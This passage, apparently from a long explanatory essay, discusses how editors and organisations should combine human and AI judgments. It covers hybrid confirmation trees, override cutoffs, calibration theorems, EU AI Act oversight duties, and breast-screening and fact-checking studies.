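final log odds = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × AI evidence

where the AI evidence is the log odds of the AI's probability minus the log odds of the base rate. The low weight of 0.26 is under-reliance, since the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less influence than their own. They also treated that evidence as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

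Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow still puts the chance at 10%. The AI's estimate is 30% because of the same shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the answer should stay at 10%, but the formula gives 17%. Giving the AI more weight would make this mistake worse. This double counting is what can make advice harmful, since the researchers prove that a radiologist who gave the AI too little weight but allowed for the overlap would always gain something from its predictions.

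They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably take over more of the cases. Radiologists may also change how they use AI. In the hospital study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, they rejected far fewer of the software's findings by the second year. That would reduce under-reliance, but the lower rejection rate doesn't suggest that they had stopped counting the same evidence twice.

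### Meehl's case for a formula

Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with statistical formulas was about how to combine information once someone has collected it. A clinician's own impression could be one of the inputs to the formula. Similarly, an editor can let referees read papers however they like and still use a fixed rule to turn their verdicts into a decision.

An early study of parole compared two ways of predicting which prisoners would do well after release: psychiatrists' judgment and a simple tally of how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every prisoner.

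A formula's main advantage is that it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A person may weigh the same facts differently after a bad night or a memorable failure, and this variation reduces accuracy even if the person's judgment is sound on average. Suppose an editor follows the majority of two referees and an AI reviewer, which is right on 88.1% of papers in the running example, but reverses it on a random tenth of papers. The editor is then right on 80.5%, which is worse than the AI reviewer alone.

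The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that because people are individuals, an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes doesn't mean that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He is right when more is known about that delinquent. But an editor who decides hundreds of papers needs a method that is right as often as possible, and has good reason to depart from the formula for unusual papers only if he or she can tell which papers those are and whether they are better or worse than the formula predicts.

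### Broken legs

Meehl also supplied the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. Similarly, a referee might know that the authors' laboratory discovered last month that its main instrument was faulty.

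People see exceptions to a formula where there are none. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the formula improves decisions only when the overrides are right more than half the time. In 1,000 papers, a formula that is right on 88.1% makes 119 mistakes. If an editor overrides it on 50 papers and is right on 30 of them, there are 10 fewer mistakes overall. If the editor is right on only 20, there are 10 more. Someone who picked the 50 papers at random would be right on about 6, so an editor has to be much better than chance at spotting the formula's mistakes to avoid making the decisions worse. If wrongly overriding the formula is three times as bad as wrongly following it, the overrides have to be right more than 75% of the time.

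When the formula gives its verdict a 90% chance of being right, a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the verdict is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a feeling that the results look too neat probably doesn't. When that probability is lower, weaker evidence is enough. In the running example, with two referees against the AI reviewer, the verdict "will not replicate" has only a 61% chance of being right, so a fact that favours replication by 1.6 to 1 would reverse it.

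Early evidence suggested that people override statistical predictions too freely. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study in which counselors who adjusted a statistical prediction tended to make it less accurate, although the result was borderline significant. The statistical table still helped the poor predictors in the study, who did as well as the good ones when allowed to use it.

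An editor can record every override and the fact that prompted it, then check later how many were right. Collecting enough overrides to judge the success rate can take a long time. An editor who was right on 24 of 40 has a success rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, which includes the break-even point. The recorded reasons may be useful sooner. If the same kind of fact keeps turning up, such as a withdrawn dataset, the editor can check for it on every paper and add it to the formula.

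### Asking a second human

A formula with unequal weights needs track records, which many editors don't have. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues developed and tested, doesn't need them. A human and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second human, uninfluenced by the AI, decides the case.

Let h be the accuracy of each human and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer in three situations:

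- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability h(1−a)h.
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1−h)ah.

With humans at 75% and the AI at 85%, these probabilities are 63.75%, 8.44% and 15.94%. They add up to 88.1%, the same accuracy as a majority vote of two humans and the AI. A majority vote of three humans at 75% would be right 84.4% of the time. The tree is more accurate than that vote whenever the AI is more accurate than the average human, because it is the same majority vote with one human replaced by the AI.

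Consulting a second referee only when the first disagrees with the AI reviewer also saves work. They disagree on 32.5% of papers, so the editor needs an average of 1.325 referees per paper. A panel of three humans, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would take an average of 2.375. Even an editor who already has two referees and an AI reviewer loses nothing by holding the second referee back until the first and the AI disagree, because two matching votes already decide a majority of three.

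It makes sense to save the best referee for disputed papers, because the tree's accuracy depends a good deal on the tiebreaker's. If the tiebreaker has accuracy t, the tree is right on 63.75% of papers plus a fraction t of the 32.5% in dispute. A tiebreaker who is right 85% of the time raises the total to 91.4%, while one who is right 65% of the time lowers it to 84.9%, slightly below the AI reviewer alone.

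The AI reviewer is right on 65% of its disputes with the first referee, so the tree beats the AI alone only if the tiebreaker is right on more than 65% of the disputed papers, which may be harder than the rest. The tiebreaker is less likely to do that if the two referees tend to make the same errors. If the referees' errors have correlation r and the AI's errors are independent of theirs, the tree's accuracy is 88.1% minus 13.1 percentage points times r. At r = 0.3 it is 84.2%, slightly below the AI reviewer's 85%.

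### The tree against human majorities

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets. Two contained skin-cancer diagnoses by dermatologists, two contained forecasts of world events, and the other two concerned deepfake videos and whether defendants would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking by taking judgments that people had already made independently, forming every possible pair of humans for each case, and adding the machine's answer to each pair.

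The tree was more accurate than a majority of three humans in all six datasets, by 2.3 points for predicting rearrest to 10.4 points for one of the skin-cancer sets, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people, which suggests that the machine contributed something that adding more humans could not.

But the tree was less accurate than the machine alone in every dataset. This is partly because, in five of the six datasets, people's judgments were more closely related to one another than to the machine's, so the tiebreaker too often repeated the first human's mistake. In the sixth, on rearrest, the machine was only slightly more accurate than the people, but their judgments were so similar that there was little to gain from combining them.

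The comparison with three humans therefore suits an organisation that must have a human approve every decision, but not one that is free to use the machine alone. The tree meets the approval requirement because at least one human always supports the final verdict. The results may also slightly overstate how well the machines perform compared with people, because the researchers trained three of the machines for these particular tasks, and most of the people who judged the deepfakes, forecasts and defendants were online recruits rather than experts.

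If the AI gives probabilities, the decision-maker can also make the tree guard more against one kind of error than the other by moving the AI's cutoff for saying "yes". If the cutoff is so low that the AI always says "yes", one human "yes" is enough for a final "yes". If it is so high that the AI always says "no", both humans have to say "yes". A cancer clinic that fears missing tumours would choose a low cutoff, while an investor who fears bad purchases would choose a high one. In every dataset, at least one cutoff gave both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms than the human majority.

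### The tree against AI advice

In April 2026, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the more common arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, again pairing existing judgments. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gains ranged from 0.2 points for classifying beer reviews to 6.6 for detecting fake hotel reviews. In four datasets, the interval included zero.

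The difference comes from how people settle disagreements. The AI was right and the human wrong in 21% of all cases, while the human was right and the AI wrong in 13%. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct and contradicted them, but rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who hadn't seen the advice, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Multiplying these rates by the shares of cases gives a rough comparison of four ways to settle the disagreements.

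| Who settles the dispute | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Disputes settled correctly, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first human, ignoring the AI | 0% | 100% | 13% |
| The first human, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5% |
| A tiebreaker who hasn't seen the advice | 71% | 47% | 21% |
| The AI | 100% | 0% | 21% |

Advised people rejected 66% of correct opposing advice (under-reliance) and accepted 20% of wrong opposing advice (over-reliance). Under-reliance did much more damage because it was more frequent and because the AI was right in most disputes. When people kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right only about 43% of the time. That is below the 50% needed to justify overriding a formula, so on average these people saw reasons for an exception where there were none.

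The tiebreakers were much worse than the advised people at spotting the AI's errors. They did better overall because they judged the case afresh, with no earlier answer to defend. The table also suggests that they settled about as many disputes correctly as the AI would have, so the tree's advantage over advice is much clearer than any advantage over the AI itself.

With the same habits, the referee in the running example would gain little from reading the AI review. The referee and the AI reviewer are both right on 63.75% of papers. The referee would correctly keep their own verdict on another 9% and correctly switch to the AI reviewer's on 7.2%, so they would be right on 80% in total. This is better than the 75% the referee gets alone, but worse than the AI reviewer's 85% and the tree's 88.1%.

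Telling the referee to trust the AI more would help only up to a point. Berger and colleagues separate a person's general willingness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. The referee adopted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which indicates little of that ability. In their model, a referee whose ability doesn't improve does best by accepting almost all of the AI's advice, and would then be right on about 85.2% of papers, barely better than letting the AI reviewer decide. To match the tree while still rejecting 80% of wrong advice, the referee would have to adopt 72% of correct advice instead of 34%.

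Adding an explanation to the AI's advice rarely made people as accurate as the tree. The tree was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that included an explanation or similar help, and clearly less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time without help. A human tiebreaker on that task is hardly better than chance, so people did better when they saw the AI's answer and followed it. The tree is a poor choice for any task that the available humans can't do.

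The tree also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human labour. It needed a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, while an advised human works alone. Some of the 4.45 points therefore come from another person's opinion, and a fairer test would give the advised human a colleague too. Real tiebreakers may also behave differently from the people in the data, who didn't know their judgments would settle a dispute. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI disagreed may take more care, or may try to guess which of them said what.

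When the researchers grouped people by skill, the tree beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate people and by 1.9 for the most accurate. The choice of tiebreaker made a larger difference. The least accurate group did 17 points better than with advice when one of the most accurate people broke ties, but every group did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with advice when one of the least accurate people did.

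### Who should see what, and when

To keep the two assessments separate, the referee should record a verdict, and preferably a probability, before seeing the AI review. The AI reviewer should likewise work without the referee's report. This first stage is also a good time to give the referee any information the AI lacks, such as the clinical histories that helped the radiologists.

Recording a verdict first doesn't make people good at using advice afterwards. In six of the ten datasets, the same people had judged the cases without help before seeing the AI's advice, and they still held on to too many wrong answers. So when the referee and the AI reviewer disagree, someone other than the referee should decide.

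If the editor has reliable track records or calibrated probabilities, a formula can settle the disagreement without another review. With only one referee's vote and one AI vote, however, the best formula just follows whichever is more accurate, so a second referee is the only source of new information. That referee should see the paper but neither verdict. If the editor also sends the second referee a few papers on which the first referee and the AI agreed, the second referee won't know which papers are in dispute, and the editor can check for errors that the first referee and the AI share.

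A second referee who sees only the paper may miss a decisive fact that the AI reviewer or the first referee has found, such as a table that contradicts the text. The editor can therefore ask for the second referee's verdict before showing them the reasons on both sides. The referee may then change the verdict if they can name and confirm a specific fact, but not because one side sounds more confident. The editor should keep both the original and the revised verdict, since comparing them with later outcomes is the only way to find out whether the changes help.

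The editor should work out what verdict the formula or the tiebreaker implies before reading the arguments, and then ask whether anything in the reports is strong enough to justify departing from it. An editor who reads the arguments first will usually form an opinion before seeing the votes and, like the advised people in the experiments, will then have their own answer to defend.

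## When an AI vote should override a human one

When a referee and an AI reviewer disagree about a paper and nobody else can break the tie, the editor has to let one's vote override the other's. If the AI has a better overall record, that is a good reason to override the referee, but it isn't sufficient. Accepting a bad paper and rejecting a good one may not be equally harmful, and the record may not cover papers like this one.

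### How often the AI is right in a dispute

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side of every dispute is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the human's, and D the share of cases on which they disagree. Cases that both get right add equally to a and h, so any difference between the two accuracies comes from the disputes. The share of cases on which only the AI is right therefore exceeds the share on which only the human is right by a − h. Together the two shares make up D, so the AI alone is right on (D + a − h)/2 of all cases. Dividing by D gives the chance that the AI is right in a dispute:

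(D + a − h)/(2D)

In the running example, the AI reviewer is 85% accurate and the referee is 75% accurate. If their errors are independent, D is 32.5% and the formula gives the 65% found earlier. If they share some errors and disagree on only 20% of papers, the AI is right in 75% of the disputes. Its ten-point lead in accuracy then comes from fewer disputes, so it must be right in a larger share of them.

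The formula doesn't assume independent errors, and its result is above one half whenever the AI is more accurate than the human. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the editor knows nothing else about the paper, the editor should follow the AI's vote, however small its advantage in accuracy.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two assessors can disagree and both be wrong, so D should count only the cases where exactly one is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with the majority answer of several people on questions about science, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of questions and the human majority on 49.9%. Only the human majority was right on 8.9%, so the AI was right in about 76% of the cases where exactly one of them was.

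The AI and the humans were much more evenly matched in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,957 tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and dishonest AI answers. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the tasks and committees of three people on 62.5%, so always following the AI would have been 2.8 points better than always following the humans. The AI alone was right on 15.5% of tasks and the humans alone on 12.7%, which means the AI was right in 55% of their disagreements. Picking the correct side in every disagreement would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

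An editor needs a fairly long record to show that the AI is usually right when it disagrees with a human. In the running example, 100 checked papers contain about 32 disputes. If the AI is right in 21 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 48% to 80%, so the AI and the human may be right equally often. The editor would need about 250 checked papers to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI is right more often.

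### Overriding in one direction only

If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the editor needs a cutoff for acting, which here means relying on the paper's result. A false alarm, at a cost of C_FP, is relying on a result that doesn't replicate. A miss, at a cost of C_FN, is failing to rely on one that does. If the chance of replication is p, relying on the result has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and not relying on it has an expected cost of pC_FN. Relying on it is better when

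p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the editor should rely on a result only when it has at least a 75% chance of replicating. In the running example, that chance is 65% when the AI votes "will replicate" and the referee disagrees, and 35% when their votes are reversed. Both are below 75%, so the editor shouldn't rely on the result in either case. The AI's vote therefore overrides the referee's only when the AI votes "will not replicate".

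If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the probability cutoff for acting is 0.25, and the AI should override the human only when it votes that the event will happen. With any cutoff between 0.35 and 0.65, it should override the human whichever way it votes.

The AI may also be more reliable in one direction than the other. In the next table, the AI reviewer from the section on track records is right on 95% of papers that replicate but only 75% of those that don't. The referee is right on 75% of both, and their errors are independent.

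| Share of papers that replicate | AI right, all disputes | AI right when it votes "will" | AI right when it votes "will not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 56% | 83% |
| 30% | 59% | 35% | 92% |

If only 30% of papers replicate, the AI is still right in most of its disagreements with the referee, but it is wrong in most of those where it predicts that the paper will replicate. Even if both kinds of error are equally bad, the editor should let the AI override the referee only when it predicts that the paper will not replicate. The overall formula doesn't show this difference, so the editor should calculate how often the AI is right for each kind of disagreement separately.

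### Why calibration isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following the more confident assessor, or averaging the two, can do worse than either assessor alone, even when both give calibrated probabilities. An editor therefore cannot safely use these rules in place of a record of disputes.

They consider fixed rules that turn the assessors' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict, and they measure success by the share of correct verdicts. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate assessor, whatever the set of cases. They prove that every reliable rule must always follow the same assessor, unless another assessor is certain and gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen assessor says exactly 0.5, the rule can give either verdict as long as it is always the same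 one.)

Two imaginary journals show why. Each has 100 papers, and the referee and the AI give the same probabilities equally often at both.

| Referee's probability | AI's probability | Papers | Replicate at journal A | Replicate at journal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Both assessors are calibrated at both journals. Of the 50 papers to which the referee gives 0.8, for example, 40 replicate at each journal. Each assessor alone is right on 70% of papers. An editor who follows the more confident assessor, or averages the probabilities, predicts replication for all 20 disputed papers and is right on 80% of papers at journal B but only 60% at journal A. An editor who predicts failure for all 20 is right on only 60% at journal B. The only way to avoid falling below 70% at either journal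 is to predict replication for one kind of dispute and failure for the other, which means always following the same assessor.

High confidence alone doesn't settle a disagreement between assessors. Judgments made with a calibrated probability of 0.95 are wrong in one case in twenty, and those could be the cases on which the other assessor disagrees. Judgments made with a calibrated probability of 1 are never wrong, so nothing the other assessor knows could change them. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors. An AI reviewer that prints "100%" doesn't have this calibrated certainty. A fact that anyone can confirm comes closer, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up to the stated total.

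The theorem does not apply to an editor who keeps a joint record of both probabilities and the outcome for each paper. At journal A, the editor would soon learn from this record that disputed papers fail to replicate, and could then be right on 80% of papers. At both journals, 60% of papers replicate. If the two assessors' evidence were independent, 64% of these disputed papers would replicate, and the editor could safely say "yes". But nobody can guarantee that a human and an AI have independent evidence when both read the same paper.

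The theorem also doesn't apply if the editor reports a probability and wants a good Brier score. Averaging the two forecasts is safe for that editor, because the average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the mean of the two forecasters' scores, and so never worse than the weaker forecaster's. At both journals, each assessor scores 0.200 and the average forecast scores 0.192. Averaging isn't safe for an editor who must accept or reject, since at journal A verdicts based on the average forecast would be right less often than either assessor's.

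### The argument for letting the AI decide

The case for an AI override depends on five premises:

1. The AI is right often enough in disputes of this kind.
2. Its record covers the case at hand.
3. The measure of success reflects what is at stake.
4. The human's work stays good when the AI can overrule it.
5. Someone remains accountable for the decision.

People who disagree with an AI often have a reason, such as knowing that the laboratory's instrument was faulty, and critics can cite this against the first premise. If such reasons were usually good, humans would have won more of the disputes on record. But the editor can't tell from the record whether the reason in a particular dispute is good, so they can exempt disputes in which the referee names a fact that someone can check.

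A single record can also hide differences between tasks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, it was relatively common for only the humans to be right in tasks about deceptive AI behaviour. When only one side was right on questions about bias and fairness, it was more often the AI.

The second premise can fail when new cases differ from those in the record. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google program trained on a set of images of which only 0.9% came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, the share of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower when screening used the AI than when two humans read the images, although this comparison included only 35 cancers. A decision-maker can restrict the override to the kinds of case that the AI has handled well. The Google program already excluded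 some women, such as those with implants, who would still need two human readers.

Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. If other teams repeat only the studies that the referee expected to replicate, the AI will have voted "will not" in every dispute with a known outcome. With the AI reviewer in the earlier table and half of all papers replicating, the AI would be right in 83% of those disputes. An editor who trusted it equally when it votes "will" would be badly misled, because it is right in only 56% of disputes where it votes that way. Collecting more outcomes in the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake.

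The remedy is to collect some outcomes that the usual procedure would never produce. The editor could arrange replications for a random tenth of the papers that the AI backs and the referee doesn't. In this example, about 210 of every 1,000 papers fall into that group, so the editor would get about 21 outcomes. Where acting on a random sample would be unethical, a decision-maker can sometimes follow up everyone instead, as the breast-screening study did.

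The third premise is doubtful because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Relying on a false result about a drug dose can do much more harm than relying on one about survey wording. The editor can set different cutoffs for different kinds of paper and use the AI only to estimate the probability that a result is false. If people disagree about how bad each mistake is, a good record of predicting outcomes doesn't entitle the AI to settle that question. The record may also become less relevant once the AI's vote decides cases, because authors will have more reason to rewrite their papers to win its vote.

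A referee whose vote the AI can always overrule has less reason to read carefully. Less careful reading wouldn't directly affect the verdicts, since the AI decides them, but it would make the referee's disagreement less useful as a warning. If the referee's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, the AI's chance of being right would go from 94% to 89% on papers where they agree and from 65% to 79% on papers where they disagree. The editor would then find it much harder to tell which papers needed another look.

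Shi and colleagues found a related loss when AI assisted people instead of overruling them. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that had seen a list of the AI's most likely answers were right 20.6% of the time. In a similar comparison with Google's Gemini, which divided each task into smaller questions, accuracy was 36.2% without assistance and 21.8% with it. These comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the lower accuracy, but they give another reason for referees to vote before seeing the AI's answer. The editor could also let the referee's vote decide a random share of disputes, so that careful reading still matters.

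When the AI reverses a referee's verdict, the editor can be held accountable for the result, while the referee can't fairly be and the AI can't be at all. The editor chose the rule, its cutoff and the cases it covers, and should be able to explain those choices and suspend the rule when it fails. But the editor is really responsible only if he or she checks the outcomes and has the authority to reverse a verdict.

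### Human oversight under EU law

As of 27 July 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

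Article 14 doesn't appear to require a person to decide every case. An organisation could let the AI's vote stand by default, but a rule that left nobody able to reverse it would be hard to reconcile with the text.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A finding of no match doesn't need this confirmation. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

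These duties don't apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), one reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, as the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

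People with the legal power to reverse an AI's decision won't necessarily use that power well. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who warns that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea. An organisation therefore needs to record when its overseers reverse the AI and how often those reversals are right.

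### Breast screening: what arbitrators overruled

In the NHS breast-screening programme, two people read each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. A further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. Some centres also use it to check recalls that both readers agreed on.

Warren and colleagues used past X-rays to test what would happen if Google's program replaced the second reader. They selected 50,000 women from two London centres and could analyse 45,602 of them. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations, 5,283 for the human-AI arrangement and the rest for the usual two human readers. The arbitrators saw the first reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked, so they were not independent tiebreakers.

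The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so they could count cancers that the original screening had missed, including those found between screenings or at the next one three years later. In the table, "before" counts a recall by either reader.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
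| All cancers recalled | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pair recalled more than twice as many of the cancers that the original screening had missed. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, but also most of the false alarms. The arbitrators considered 3,124 AI recalls of women without cancer and overruled 2,307 (73.8%). They also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of those cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening.

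The AI clearly shouldn't have decided every recall. If all 2,400 overruled recalls had stood, the share of women recalled would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. The additional recalls would have included about 25 unnecessary ones for each woman with cancer, compared with four among the recalls the arbitrators did make. Under the cost formula, letting them all stand would be worthwhile only if missing one of these cancers were at least 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

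Even that ratio is favourable to the AI, because a recall doesn't guarantee that doctors find the cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. If only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer had received an earlier diagnosis, there would have been about 49 unhelpful recalls for each earlier diagnosis.

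But the arbitrators weren't good at recognising the AI's early detections, which were its main potential contribution. The AI had recalled 27% of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings and 29% of those whose cancers appeared at the next screening, or roughly 105 women in all. The arbitrators overruled 80 of these recalls, about three-quarters. They overruled almost the same proportion of recalls for women without cancer, so for early cancers arbitration worked little better than discarding recalls at random. They overruled only a few per cent of the AI's recalls for cancers that the original screening had found.

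One possible reason is that the arbitrators often had a woman's earlier X-rays, which the AI doesn't analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women in the AI arbitrations. If nothing seemed to have changed, the arbitrators may have concluded that the AI was wrong. They also saw the areas the AI had marked but not its scores, so they couldn't tell its strongest warnings from its weakest. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the scores, or sending the women with the highest scores straight to further tests. The second option would be a limited override, and the cost formula could set its cutoff.

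The case for letting the AI cancel a human recall is weaker. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of cancers detected before arbitration by 18% to 20%. But the human-AI pair missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, 35 of them high-risk. The pair also required 60% more arbitration readings.

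A cautious alternative is to let the AI reopen a case without deciding it. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI could send a woman's X-rays back for another human reading. It flagged 1,345 cases. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer, 20%, was close to the centre's usual 21.9%, and about 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one. The other 1,290 women weren't recalled for further tests, so 11 is the minimum number of cancers among the flagged women. The London results suggest that readers may have dismissed some early cancers here too.

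### Fact-checking: dividing the work by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an AI system decide only when it was confident. They asked both people and the AI whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that answer. Careful human checkers had supplied the correct answers.

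The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's otherwise, and this combination was right on 89.3%. The human verdict replaced the AI's on only 280 sentences.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
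| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

The second row follows from the overall figures. Above the confidence cutoff, the AI was about ten points more accurate than the humans, so its vote should override theirs. Below it, the humans were about eleven points more accurate, and the AI would have been right in at most 42% of disputes, even if the two had disagreed as often as those accuracies allow. Splitting the record by confidence therefore shows that the AI should not override the humans below the cutoff, even though it was more accurate overall.

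The 1.6-point gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. However, a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the exact choice wasn't critical.

The researchers then tested ways to help the human raters with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. When the majority verdicts came from raters who had seen only the evidence, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that increase, because the raters who saw the evidence worked in a later round and some may have taken part in an earlier one.

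The best arrangement also changed as the raters improved. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Seeing the evidence no longer made them more accurate on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation that divides work this way therefore has to keep measuring its people as well as its AI.

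Later studies had much less success with the same idea. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to when to ask a human, because it was much the same whether the AI was right or wrong. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided humans only 28.4%, so sending all of those questions to people would have made the results worse.

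Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing questions to either the human or the AI was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source alone. The AI's stated confidence was somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. But routing also requires humans to be right when the AI's confidence is low, and on many tasks the same questions were hard for both.

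Before dividing papers this way, an editor should sort old papers with known outcomes into groups by the AI reviewer's confidence, then compare the AI's accuracy with the referees' in each group. If the referees are no more accurate than the AI even where it is least confident, sending them those papers takes up their time without improving the verdicts.
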